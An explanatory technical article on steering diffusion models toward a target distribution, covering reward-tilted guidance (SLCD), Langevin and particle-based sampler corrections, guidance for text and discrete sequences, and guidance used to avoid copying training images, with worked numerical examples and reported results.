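The number η sets how much the reward matters. If half the generator's samples have a reward of 0 and the other half a reward of -1, the higher-reward half makes up 73 per cent of p* at η = 1 and 99.3 per cent at η = 5.

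At each noise level, the exact noisy classifier for this label is the average of exp(η r(x_0)) over the possible clean samples. Averaging the rewards before taking the exponential gives a different answer. For example, if the reward is equally likely to be 0 or -1 and η = 5, the average of the exponentials is 0.50, but the exponential of the average reward is 0.08.

### Training on the samples that steering produces

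Oertell, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance*, turn this into a method called SLCD, short for Supervised Learning based Controllable Diffusion. A small network receives x_t and the noise level and predicts a histogram of the rewards that the finished sample might get. The guidance gradient is the gradient of

log(sum over bins of predicted share × exp(η × reward of the bin))

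Because η appears inside the average, users can change it after training without changing the network. Applying the tilt to the clean samples before averaging also avoids the mismatch that large guidance scales cause. If the predictions are exact, the guided scores are therefore those of a single noising process that starts from p*.

The obvious way to train the network is to generate samples with the base model, score them, add noise and learn to predict the scores. The training set then contains only noised versions of ordinary samples. Steering causes a distribution shift, because the network's own gradient pushes samples towards high rewards, and such samples may be very rare in the training set. Oertell and colleagues note that if rewards lie between -R and 0, some samples can be up to exp(ηR) times as common during steering as in training, or about 22,000 times for ηR = 10.

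SLCD deals with this by collecting new training data in rounds, an idea taken from an imitation-learning method called DAgger. Each training example comes from four steps:

1. Start from pure noise and run the sampler with the current network's guidance, down to a randomly chosen noise level t.
2. Finish the sample from there with the base model, without guidance.
3. Compute the reward of the finished sample.
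4. Store x_t, t and the reward.

At the end of each round, the network trains again on the data from all rounds so far.

The finish must be unguided because the histogram has to describe what the base model would produce from x_t. If guidance continued to the end, the rewards would be too high. The finish must also use the stochastic sampler, which draws from the possible clean samples in the right proportions. These proportions depend only on x_t, so the labels stay correct even though guidance produced x_t. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, because the method uses only its value.

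Oertell and colleagues prove that, for at least one round, the expected KL divergence from the sampler's output to p* is at most

starting mismatch + (1/2) T G² L² γ

Here T is the length of the sampling run and G is the largest noise coefficient in the reverse equation. The regret γ measures how much worse the networks predicted rewards across the rounds than the best single network, chosen in hindsight, would have. With typical algorithms, γ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

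The theorem's weak point is its assumption about L, that where two candidate networks' probabilities differ by some amount, their guidance gradients differ by at most L times that amount. Two networks that agree at a point must therefore have the same gradient there. The rippled classifiers of the previous section violate this assumption however large L is, because each ripple is steepest where it crosses the correct value. Oertell and colleagues also give weaker conditions based on smoothness, but the constants then include factors such as exp(4ηR), which is about 500 million when ηR = 5. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true reward histograms.

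### Results on images and biological sequences

Oertell and colleagues tested SLCD on four tasks. Two used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make images with small file sizes or high scores from an aesthetics predictor. The other two involved generating enhancers, which are DNA sequences that increase gene activity, and RNA sequences that affect how much protein a cell makes. The reward in these two tasks measured the strength of the effect.

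The baselines include best-of-N, which generates several finished samples and keeps the one with the highest reward, and sequential Monte Carlo, a particle method that reweights a batch during sampling. SVDD generates several candidates at each step and keeps a promising one, scoring them with either a learned prediction (MC) or the reward function (PM). The table gives the median reward, and higher is better throughout.

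| Method | File size (negative) | Aesthetics | DNA enhancers | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | -101.4 | 5.62 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Best-of-N | -71.2 | 6.11 | 1.81 | 0.91 |
| DPS | -60.1 | 5.61 | 3.78 | 0.43 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | -59.7 | 6.02 | 4.28 | 0.76 |
| SVDD-MC | -54.3 | 5.70 | 5.07 | 1.04 |
| SVDD-PM | -51.1 | 6.14 | 5.35 | 1.21 |
| SLCD | -13.6 | 6.31 | 7.40 | 1.31 |

SLCD had the highest median reward on every task. DPS helped with file size and DNA but hardly changed the aesthetics and RNA scores. SLCD took 6.06 seconds per image, compared with 5.99 for the base model, because its networks are only about 5 and 11 megabytes. But generating the training images for the file-size task, four rounds of 1,400, would take about nine hours at that speed.

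A method may get a higher reward only because it steers more strongly, so the table alone doesn't prove that SLCD steers better. Oertell and colleagues also compared image methods by reward and FID together. At the same reward, SLCD's images stayed closer to the base model's than those of either SVDD version, which is stronger evidence that SLCD steers better.

### Pushing a flawed reward too hard

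Even a perfect sampler for p* favours samples that the reward model overrates. Suppose one in 10,000 of the base model's samples is worthless but gets a reward of 0 because of a flaw in the reward model, while the good samples get -1. The worthless samples make up 1.5 per cent of p* at η = 5, 69 per cent at η = 10 and 99.7 per cent at η = 15. The penalty for leaving the original distribution keeps them rare only while η is small.

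For example, the images in the file-size task changed in several ways as rewards rose. In some, the subject moved to the edge of the frame, in some it shrank, and in others the whole scene became simpler. All of these changes reduce file size, but someone who wanted a compact picture of a particular animal would probably not want the animal to shrink. The reward measured file size correctly but left out what else the user cared about. In the aesthetics task, the images became more like illustrations.

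Oertell and colleagues treat a higher FID at the same reward as a sign of reward hacking, raising the score in ways its designer did not intend. But FID measures only how far the images are from the base model's, and some of that difference is what the user asked for. They also report that the images stayed diverse at large η, but they judged this by looking at examples. They did not ask people to rate the images, so the results do not show at what η the images start to look worse to viewers.

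The earlier Stable Diffusion XL example is still the clearest sign of such a decline, although no preference model steered those images. A sampler that follows a preference model's own gradient can exploit the model's errors more directly. With SLCD, a user can look for the point where the decline begins by generating images from the same prompts at several values of η, without retraining, and comparing them.

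## Can the sampler be corrected to reach the intended distribution?

SLCD reaches its target distribution by training a new guidance network. Most other methods keep the usual guided score and change the sampler. Some give each sample more time at every noise level, and others run many samples together and reweight them.

### Letting samples settle at each noise level

The guided score at noise level t is the score of the density proportional to p_t(x) p_t(y | x)^s. This density is close to a standard normal at level T and is exactly the tilted distribution at level 0. Reverse diffusion with the guided score generally does not sample from the tilted distribution, but a sampler that converges to each density before moving to the next noise level does.

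Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, proposed correcting the sampler with several Langevin steps at each noise level. Bradley and Nakkiran's similar predictor-corrector sampler alternates one deterministic step along the conditional score with one or more Langevin steps towards the density with power s.

In the earlier Gaussian example with s = 3, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.5, while ordinary stochastic guidance gives 0.3875. If each Langevin step adds as much noise as one step of the stochastic sampler, the alternating sampler gives a variance of 0.583 with one Langevin step per level, 0.538 with two and 0.517 with four. Doubling the number of Langevin steps roughly halves the error.

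Du and colleagues tested whether extra Langevin steps help more than extra noise levels. They sampled from the product of two densities in the plane and measured the average log-density of the samples under the correct product. Reverse diffusion scored -6.47. A model with enough extra noise levels to match the Langevin version's computation scored -2.92. The Langevin version scored 1.79.

They also used a noisy classifier to guide an ImageNet generator trained without labels, at 128 by 128 pixels. Some runs used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each sample a random momentum and follows it for several steps, so the sample travels further before its direction changes at random. Accuracy in the table is the share of samples that a classifier assigns to the intended class.

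| Sampler | Network output | Accuracy, per cent | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse diffusion | Score | 18.6 | 30.46 |
| Langevin steps | Score | 65.8 | 30.49 |
| Hamiltonian steps | Score | 89.9 | 26.89 |
| Langevin steps | Log-density | 66.3 | 33.45 |
| Langevin steps with accept-or-reject test | Log-density | 83.7 | 32.22 |
| Hamiltonian steps with accept-or-reject test | Log-density | 94.6 | 30.52 |

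The mismatch between noising and tilting probably doesn't explain the large gain in accuracy. Du and colleagues' formula adds the classifier's gradient unscaled, and at s = 1 reverse diffusion needs no correction if the networks are exact and the steps are small. The extra steps must therefore have compensated for learning errors or coarse sampling. Langevin steps did not change the FID, so they made the class easier to recognise without bringing the whole set of images closer to real ones.

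Bradley and Nakkiran varied the number of Langevin steps on Stable Diffusion XL, using 1,000 noise levels. More Langevin steps tended to improve image quality, while a higher scale tended to make images match the prompt better. With enough Langevin steps, some images looked good even at s = 1. These are judgements by eye. Nobody knows the tilted distribution of such a model, so we can't tell from this test whether the sampler reached it.

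The main cost is time. Du and colleagues report that sampling can take five times as long as usual.

### What step size and slow mixing still spoil

Strong guidance worsens the bias of finite Langevin steps because it narrows the target. In the Gaussian example, the upper limit on the step size e falls from 4 at s = 1 to 0.73 at s = 10.

Du and colleagues trained networks to output a log-density and used its gradient as the score, which made an accept-or-reject test possible. In two dimensions, the test raised the Langevin sampler's average log-density from 1.84 to 2.73. This approach requires a second backward pass through the network, which doubles memory and compute.

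Slow mixing is harder to repair. Suppose half of all images belong to group A and half to group B. Every image in A has the desired property, and so does half of B, but the detail that separates the two halves of B is so fine that noise hides it until late in the run. Images with the property are therefore two thirds A and one third B. The tilted distribution has the same proportions at any s, because the classifier's probability is always 0 or 1 for clean images.

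At a middle noise level, the classifier gives every noised image in B a probability of 0.5. At s = 3 the guided density multiplies B by 0.5³ = 0.125, which leaves B with 11 per cent of the samples. If the valley between A and B is by then too deep to cross, later Langevin steps can't move samples from A to B, and B's share stays near 11 per cent instead of rising to 33 per cent. Exact scores and an accept-or-reject test don't fix this, because neither moves samples across the valley in a reasonable time.

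### Weighting many samples

Particle methods can change the share of samples in a group without moving any sample across a region of low probability. They run K samples, called particles, in parallel and give each a weight that corrects for how often guidance produces it. They then replace low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones.

The simplest correction generates K samples without guidance and weights each finished sample by p(y | x)^s. This is correct for large K, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target distribution to the unguided distribution. For a class that makes up one thousandth of the data, the divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so the method needs on the order of a thousand samples to find one member of that class.

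Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, reduced this number by guiding the particles as well as weighting them. Their method, the twisted diffusion sampler (TDS), uses a function h(x) that estimates, at each noise level, how well the finished sample will satisfy the condition. Guidance follows the gradient of log h. When a guided step takes a particle from x to x', its weight is

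w = (unguided density of x' / guided density of x') × h(x') / h(x)

The first factor corrects for guidance, which draws some positions more often than the unguided sampler would. The second gives a particle more weight when its h has increased. Each particle also starts with the weight h(x_T). When these weights are multiplied along a run, the guided densities in them cancel the densities the sampler drew from, and every intermediate h cancels. This leaves the unguided density of the whole path times h for the finished sample. If h at level 0 equals p(y | x)^s, the weighted particles represent the tilted distribution, even if h was a poor estimate at every earlier level.

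This example uses four particles, the classes centred on -2 and +2, and a large step whose unguided mean is 0 and variance is 0.25. The guidance gradient at 0 is 2, so at s = 1 guidance moves the mean to 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, h is the clean classifier's probability both before and after the step, and it equals 0.5 before the step. After the step, the particles are at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.

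| New position | Density ratio | h(x') / h(x) | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 39 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 33 per cent |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 1.89 | 0.77 | 18 per cent |
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.96 | 0.44 | 10 per cent |

The exact conditional step has a mean of 0.30. The unweighted average of the four particles is 0.50, because a step this large overshoots. Their weighted average is 0.33.

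Resampling converts each particle's weight into a number of copies. One common scheme lays the four shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1, places four equally spaced points on it after a random start, and copies a particle once for each point its share covers. If the first point is at 0.10, the others are at 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. The particle at 0 gets two copies, those at 0.3 and 0.7 get one each, and the particle at 1 disappears. The two copies separate at the next step because the stochastic sampler gives them different noise, whereas a deterministic sampler would keep them identical.

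### What the particles guarantee and what they deliver

TDS uses the shortcut from the previous section as h, applying an ordinary classifier to the denoised average. Wu, Trippe and colleagues prove that the weighted particles converge to the correct conditional distribution as K grows, however inaccurate the shortcut is. Their strongest condition is that the gradients of log h stay bounded, which may fail near the end of a run if the denoising network changes sharply there. In two-dimensional tests with known answers, TDS's mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/K. Guidance without weights had a substantial error that more samples did not reduce.

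On handwritten digits, 64 particles gave almost perfect class accuracy. Results on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels were less encouraging. Wu, Trippe and colleagues ran each method for 100 steps at a scale of 10, using the same unlabelled generator.

| Method | Accuracy, per cent | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDS, 16 particles | 99.90 | 26.65 | 64.03 |
| TDS, 1 particle | 99.63 | 26.05 | 44.45 |
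| Classifier guidance with a noisy classifier | 99.17 | 14.03 | 100.33 |

Ordinary classifier guidance had by far the best FID, although it isn't guaranteed to be exact. TDS more likely did worse because its guide was weaker. It applied the classifier to denoised averages, while classifier guidance applied it to noisy images, which it was trained on. Wu, Trippe and colleagues instead suspect that the cause is the resemblance between particles from one run, but the FID was almost the same with a single particle, when every image comes from a separate run. The weight formula doesn't require denoised averages, so a noisy classifier could serve as h at the higher noise levels.

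The time TDS needs grows in proportion to the number of particles, and each step also needs a backward pass through the generator.

### A weight that costs almost nothing

With an exact noisy classifier and short steps, the weight has a simple form. Set h to p_t(y | x)^s, and let b be the variance of one step and z its random noise. Along an unguided run, the classifier's probability stays the same on average from one step to the next, because it is already an average over everything that could follow. Its logarithm therefore changes by

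sqrt(b) g z - b g²/2

and guidance at scale s adds b s g². The log of the density ratio is -sqrt(b) s g z - b s² g²/2. Multiplying the change in the log-probability by s and adding the log-ratio cancels the random terms, which leaves

log w = (b/2) s (s - 1) g²

In many dimensions, g² is the squared length of the guidance gradient. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues derived this weight in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) from the equation for how the guided density changes over time. In classifier-free guidance, g is the difference between two scores that the sampler already computes, so each weight requires almost no extra computation.

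The formula agrees with the earlier results. At s = 1, all the weights stay equal because guidance with the exact gradient needs no correction. In the Gaussian example, g is proportional to x, so samples far from the centre gain weight. This widens the distribution, which guidance had made too narrow.

In the example with groups A and B, samples in A have no gradient and their weights don't change. Samples in B gain weight by a factor of four on average when the fine detail appears, which raises B's total weight relative to A from 0.125 to 0.5. This restores B's correct share of one third, as long as some samples were in B to begin with.

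### Why the weights collapse

A common measure of how evenly the weight is spread across the K particles is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For the four particles above, it is 3.3.

The effective sample size can fall very fast in high dimensions. If the log-weights of K particles follow a Gaussian with variance V, the effective sample size is about K times exp(-V) when K is large. If each coordinate adds an independent variance of 0.01, the effective sample size with one coordinate is about 99 per cent of K. For a small image with 3,072 coordinates, V is 30.7 and the effective sample size formula gives about K divided by 20 trillion, so in practice one particle has nearly all the weight.

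Strong guidance spreads the weights further because the log-weights scale with s(s - 1). If the paths stay the same, raising s from 2 to 5.5 multiplies every log-weight by about 12 and V by about 150. Resampling at every step prevents one enormous imbalance at the end, but the surviving samples all descend from a few ancestors.

Skreta and colleagues saw this on Stable Diffusion XL, where their method produced batches of nearly identical images. They tried two workarounds. The first kept one image from each batch of 64 and ran a new batch for the next image. The second, which they call "clipped", divided the log-weights by a constant and resampled only during part of the run.

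| Method | Scale | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| One image per batch | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Clipped weights | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

CLIP score and GenEval measure how well the image matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts human preference. Higher is better for all three. The best results came from the clipped version, which loses the guarantee because shrinking the weights changes the distribution they represent. The particle versions also ran 64 samples for each distinct image, and the test, which used only eight prompts, did not compare them with the best of 64 samples from ordinary guidance. The results therefore show that selecting among particles can improve the match with a prompt, but not that images from the tilted distribution look better.

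Both groups found the worst imbalance near the end of sampling. On digits, the effective sample size of TDS rose towards 64 for most of the run, then dropped by half in the last few steps. Stopping slightly early and returning the denoised average preserves more variety but introduces a small error.

### Getting the tilt from the denoiser itself

In *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, McDonald and Bartlett (2026) change the denoiser's input rather than its output, and use neither weights nor an added gradient.

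The idea works for a linear tilt, which multiplies the density of clean samples by exp(v·x_0) for some fixed vector v. Given a noised sample x_t, the denoised average weights each clean sample by its density times

exp(sqrt(a) x_t·x_0 / (1 - a) - a |x_0|² / (2(1 - a)))

The tilt adds v·x_0 to the exponent. Moving the input from x_t to

x_t + v (1 - a)/sqrt(a)

has exactly the same effect. The denoised average of the tilted distribution is therefore the original denoised average at a shifted point. In the toy case with clean values of -1 and +1, a = 0.5 and a noised value of 0.5, the average was 0.61. A tilt with v = 1 moves the input to 1.21 and the average to 0.94, which is the value that Bayes' rule gives.

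With an exact denoiser, these averages all belong to one noising process that starts from the tilted distribution, so ordinary reverse diffusion is exact. But a strong tilt moves the input far from the network's training inputs. McDonald and Bartlett solve this problem only for data whose coordinates are all -1 or +1. All such samples have the same length, so the term with |x_0|² drops out, and they can replace a query at one noise level with an equivalent query at another. They also randomly rescale coordinates during training to cover the inputs the network will need to handle.

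Most properties are not linear in the data. For a property that is either present or absent, McDonald and Bartlett append its value, +1 or -1, to each training sample as an extra coordinate. Tilting the distribution along that coordinate then makes the property more or less likely. One trained network works for every tilt strength, but each new property requires training a new one.

McDonald and Bartlett tested the method on problems small enough to check exactly. There are 288 valid 4 by 4 Sudoku grids. In 3,000 valid samples, a sampler with the exact denoiser found all 288 and passed a test of uniformity. With the trained network, it found 287 but favoured some over others and failed the test. On 9 by 9 grids, at a tilt that should make 95 per cent of samples valid, 87 per cent were valid. The method's exactness therefore depends on how well the network has learned. McDonald and Bartlett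 leave larger problems to future work.

### A guarantee other than exactness

In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) studied what ordinary guidance improves without correction. They proved that it lowers the average of 1/p(y | x) over finished samples, compared with an unguided conditional sampler that starts from the same noise. The proof covers very general data but assumes the stochastic sampler. The main result also assumes exact scores and infinitely small steps.

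The mechanism is short. Along an unguided conditional run, 1/p_t(y | x_t) stays the same on average. A guided step moves the sample by an extra b (s - 1) g, which lowers this quantity by

b (s - 1) g² / p_t(y | x_t)

The reductions add up over the run, so the final average is lower whenever s is above 1 and the gradient is not zero everywhere.

This average depends mostly on the worst samples. Suppose three samples have a probability of 0.9 and a fourth has 0.01. The average reciprocal is 25.8. If guidance changed these probabilities to 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the average reciprocal would fall to 1.75, even though three of the four probabilities fell and their average dropped from 0.68 to 0.58. In ImageNet experiments with 20,000 samples per setting, Jiao and colleagues found that the probability fell for some samples at every scale they tried. The theorem also doesn't cover diversity, and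 it compares guidance only with no guidance, so it doesn't prove that a higher scale is better than a lower one.

The same argument applies to any positive reward. The sampler uses a second score, learned from training data weighted by the reward. This guarantees a higher average reward, which is a weaker guarantee than sampling from the correct distribution. In one example, the reward peaks at 2 and the data distribution has peaks at -1 and +1. At high guidance scales, the samples gathered near 2 and no longer resembled the data.

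### Does exactness matter?

People who make illustrations usually have no particular distribution in mind. They raise the scale until the pictures look right, and there is no special reason to expect samples from the tilted distribution at s = 7.5 to look better than what the ordinary sampler produces. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that perceived quality is not the same as closeness to the true distribution. For example, if the training images from the web are cluttered and the user wants a single clear subject, a sampler that reproduced the data perfectly would be worse for that user.

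Some of the mismatch is also equivalent to a change in the guidance scale s. In the Gaussian example, stochastic guidance at s = 2 gives exactly the tilted distribution for s = 2.43, so a user who tunes the scale by eye would never notice the difference. A change of scale doesn't explain the mismatch in general, since guidance can also change the shape of a distribution or the proportions of its groups.

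Illustrators may be using a high scale to compensate for an inaccurate sampler, which is the strongest reason for them to care about correcting it. Wu, Trippe and colleagues had a person judge 640 digits at each setting. With plain guidance or two particles, scales of 2 or 3 improved the digits. With 64 particles, every scale above 1 made them worse, although a neural classifier still gave better ratings at higher scales. Bradley and Nakkiran obtained good images at s = 1 with many Langevin steps, which also suggests that a more accurate sampler reduces the need for a high scale. But the digits are a very simple case with one judge, and on ImageNet the particle method did worse than ordinary guidance. For large image models, tuning the scale still takes less computation than correcting the sampler.

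In scientific inference, by contrast, the problem fixes the target. The probability p(y | x) describes a measuring instrument, s is 1, and the spread of the samples is part of the answer. In the previous section's example of a value measured as 1, a 95 per cent interval from the shortcut's stochastic sampler would contain the true value only 84 per cent of the time, and one from the deterministic sampler about 3 per cent of the time.

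Physicists have similar needs because they compute averages over samples. Skreta and colleagues trained a model of 13 interacting particles at one temperature and sampled at a lower one, which amounts to raising the density to the power 2.5. Their weights cut the error in the distribution of energies from 14.7 to 6.3, compared with 9.8 for a model trained directly at the lower temperature. With a different noise setting, the energy error rose from 6.5 to 7.0, but the error in the distances between particles more than halved.

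Even a perfect correction makes the sampler match only the generator's conditional distribution, which may differ from the real one. If a generator of medical scans makes tumours ten times too rare, an exact sampler conditioned on a measurement will also give them too little probability, and adding more particles will not reveal the error.

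## What has been steered beyond image classes?

Classifier guidance moves a sample a short way along a gradient. This works for pictures because a pixel can become slightly brighter. But text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "cut". Some researchers convert the text into continuous numbers before adding noise, so that gradients exist again. Others keep the tokens and replace the gradient with a comparison between neighbouring sequences.

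### Making text match a formal pattern

*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) introduces Diffinity, a method that steers the language model PLAID towards text that matches a regular expression. A regular expression is a formal pattern, such as c(a|u)t, which matches only "cat" and "cut". PLAID represents each token by 32 numbers and runs ordinary diffusion on them. At every noise level, its decoder turns the noised numbers into a table of the probability of each token at each position, and Diffinity uses this table to steer the text.

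Diffinity needs no trained classifier because it calculates the probability of a match directly. Suppose the table gives "c" a probability of 0.7 in the first position, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 in the second, and "t" 0.5 in the third. The probability of a match is then

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.28

Diffinity turns a longer pattern into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them at each token. Multiplying one matrix of transition probabilities per position gives the total probability of all matching strings without listing them. Guidance uses the gradient of the log of this total, backpropagated through the decoder to the noised numbers.

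The probability that Kim and colleagues describe as exact is exact only if the tokens at different positions are independent. Suppose the clean text is equally likely to be "ab" or "ba", and both match the pattern. The true probability of a match is 1, but the table gives each letter a probability of 0.5 in each position, so the calculation returns 0.5. Its gradient may then steer the text when no steering is needed.

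The results also suggest that the gradient or the generator was inexact, or that the steps were too large. With an exact gradient, an exact generator and small steps, guidance at scale 1 would make every output match its pattern. But when the patterns described JSON, a common format for structured data, only 30.4 per cent of outputs matched at scale 1, rising to 68.4 per cent at scale 2.5.

At a guidance scale of 2.5, 92.9 per cent of outputs matched the requested pattern in a test of 110 natural-language patterns, such as a given word appearing second. GPT-2 Large, which writes from left to right, matched 20.5 per cent of the time, even with a filter that removed tokens that would break the pattern. It often kept extending one word until it ran out of space. LLaDA, a much stronger diffusion model, almost always matched with a similar filter, but its text became incoherent. Its perplexity,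 which is lower when another language model finds the text more predictable, rose from 23.9 to 222.8.

Diffinity's perplexity was 60.0, close to the 61.6 of unguided PLAID. But guidance lowered fluency, as rated by a language model from 0 to 100, from 46.0 to 35.8, and generation usually took two to three times as long.

Trained classifiers did far worse. Kim and colleagues trained three, and the best scored a matching text above a non-matching one 81 per cent of the time. Guidance with this classifier raised the average score it gave the outputs from 0.4 to 0.6, but only 2.3 per cent of the natural-language outputs matched, and none of the JSON did. One missing bracket makes JSON invalid, so a classifier for this task needs to be sensitive to single tokens.

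### Replacing the gradient with a ratio

Discrete diffusion adds noise to the tokens themselves, usually by replacing them with a blank called a mask. The sampler starts with every token masked and reveals tokens at random times. The model gives each possible change a rate, which is the chance of that change per unit of time.

Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models*, applied Bayes' rule to these rates. For a change from sequence x to sequence x', the result is

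guided rate = unguided rate × (p_t(y | x') / p_t(y | x))^s

A change that doubles the classifier's probability therefore happens twice as often at s = 1 and eight times as often at s = 3.

Bayes' rule normally requires a sum over every sequence that could come next. A DNA sequence of 500 letters has 4^500 possible successors if any number of letters may change. But in continuous time, two letters never change at the same moment, so the sum has only 1,501 terms, one for no change and one for each of the three other letters at each of the 500 positions.

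Even 1,501 classifier evaluations per step take a lot of compute, so Nisonoff and colleagues also tested using the classifier's gradient at x to estimate the log-ratios for all neighbouring sequences with one forward and one backward pass. This is possible because a neural classifier treats its input as ordinary numbers, even if it only receives valid sequences.

They tried both versions on molecules, DNA and proteins. With DNA enhancers for eight cell types, the exact ratios and the shortcut performed about equally well, and both beat classifier guidance on a continuous representation of the same sequences. With molecules written as strings of characters, guidance moved the number of rings towards the requested value. But stronger guidance produced more strings that did not describe a molecule, so they stopped at s = 2.

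The protein experiment steered towards sequences that fold into a given shape and are at least as stable as the natural protein. Exact guidance matched or beat every other method on seven of eight proteins. On the eighth, the shortcut did better. Nisonoff and colleagues suspect that the noisy predictor was miscalibrated, in which case following it exactly can be worse than following it roughly. They measured stability with their own predictive model, not in a laboratory, so some of the successes may be sequences whose stability the model overestimates.

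### Two tokens are enough to miss the tilted distribution

Suppose a sequence has two letters, each A or C, and all four pairs are equally common. The property y is "contains at least one A". Before the sampler reveals a letter, the probability of y is 0.75. After it reveals one letter, the probability is 1 if that letter is A and 0.5 if it is C.

| Change | p(y) before | p(y) after | Factor at s = 1 | Factor at s = 3 |
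|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter revealed is A | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 |
| First letter revealed is C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Either letter, after an A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, after a C | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| C, after a C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At s = 1, the first letter the sampler reveals is A two thirds of the time, and AA, AC and CA each make up a third of the finished sequences. This matches the tilted distribution, which has the same proportions at any s. But at s = 3, the first letter revealed is A eight times out of nine, so AA makes up 44 per cent of the samples, and AC and CA 28 per cent each.

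He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, derived the general formula, assuming exact rates and no error from finite steps. With a single token, masked diffusion does reach the tilted distribution. With two, it multiplies the tilted probability of each pair by a factor proportional to

1/c(first token) + 1/c(second token)

where c is the average of p(y | pair)^s over the pairs with that token in that position, divided by p(y | that token alone)^s. In the example at s = 3, c is 1 for A and 0.5/0.125 = 4 for C. The factor is therefore 2 for AA and 1.25 for AC, which gives the 44 and 28 per cent. The cause is the same as in the continuous case: guidance acts on half-finished samples.

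Guidance also changes how fast the tokens appear. At s = 3, the factors for the first letter average 1.33, so the sampler reveals it a third faster than without guidance. After a C, the factors average 4. This extra speed can damage the result because a practical sampler takes finite steps and may reveal several tokens in one step without adjusting them to each other.

Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, correct the speed by rescaling the guided probabilities so that they add up to one. The change takes one line of code, and they report better images and less sensitivity to the guidance scale. In the two-letter example, it would leave the finished proportions at 44, 28 and 28 per cent, because it affects when letters appear but not which ones.

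Their analysis also showed that strong guidance hurts early, when most tokens are masked, and helps later. This agrees with the image measurements, where guidance at high noise reduced variety. In the example, using s = 1 for the first letter and s = 3 for the second would restore the correct thirds.

Early errors are hard to repair in masked diffusion because a revealed token normally stays fixed. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, instead use noise that replaces tokens with random ones. Their sampler can keep editing every position until the end, and they found that this makes it easier to guide.

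### Steering away from training images

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which is a problem if the images are private or under copyright. *CPSample* (Kazdan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses guidance to prevent this without retraining the generator.

They label each training image 0 or 1 by coin flip and train a noisy classifier to predict the labels. The labels have nothing to do with what the images show, so the classifier can only learn them by memorising the images. High confidence in either label is therefore a sign that a half-finished sample is close to a training image. When the probability of one label falls below a threshold, such as 0.001, the sampler follows the gradient towards that label. Otherwise it takes an ordinary step.

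Labels assigned by coin flip avoid two problems. Labels for real attributes would steer the content of the pictures, and a classifier that separates training images from held-out ones could push samples towards copies of the held-out ones.

The theoretical guarantee depends on the classifier being smooth. Suppose the classifier gives every training image's label a probability of at least 0.95, and its output changes by at most L per unit of distance. If it gives neither label a probability above 0.8 for a finished sample, that sample must be at least 0.15/L away from every training image. L is hard to measure for a real network, so the guarantee rarely gives a usable distance.

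Kazdan and colleagues first fine-tuned their generators on small subsets of the data to make copying common enough to measure. The table gives the share of samples whose similarity to the nearest training image exceeded a threshold for near-copies.

| Images | Without protection, per cent | With CPSample, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.25 | 0.00 |
| CelebA (faces) | 12.5 | 0.10 |
| LSUN Church (churches) | 0.73 | 0.04 |

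CPSample reduced image quality moderately, raising FID from 3.17 to 4.97 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.27 to 2.97 on CelebA. Generators trained with differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one image can affect the model, had FIDs of 8.4 or more on CIFAR-10, but CPSample does not offer that guarantee. One test that tries to tell training images from others by how well the model reconstructs them failed against CPSample, but other tests might succeed. Anyone with the generator's weights can also run it without the classifier.

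The method is weakest when the training set contains duplicates, which models are especially likely to copy. If two identical images get opposite labels, the classifier can do no better than output 0.5 for both, so the sampler does not intervene. With five copies, the chance that all the random labels agree is only 1 in 16. Removing duplicates or giving them the same label would help. Very large collections are also a problem, because memorising random labels becomes harder. The largest collection that Kazdan and colleagues protected had 180,000 images.

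Their test on Stable Diffusion covered three prompts. With the right settings, CPSample could prevent the copies, but not reliably across random seeds or with stronger text guidance, and they acknowledge that earlier methods protect this model better. Independent tests of CPSample are hard to find. Later studies of Stable Diffusion use larger tests and other defences. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026), for example, compares defences on 3,000 prompts known to trigger copies in one version of the model and 219 in another. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, report that many defences weaken the prompt's overall influence, which can make images worse and less faithful to the prompt. Their own method suppresses only the few parts of the network most closely linked to copying.

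### Keeping images within safety limits

The same approach can steer away from nudity or violence, with "the finished image is safe" as the property y. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that training a noisy classifier for this property would require images at every noise level, together with their prompts. They therefore apply an existing detector of unsafe content to the denoised average.

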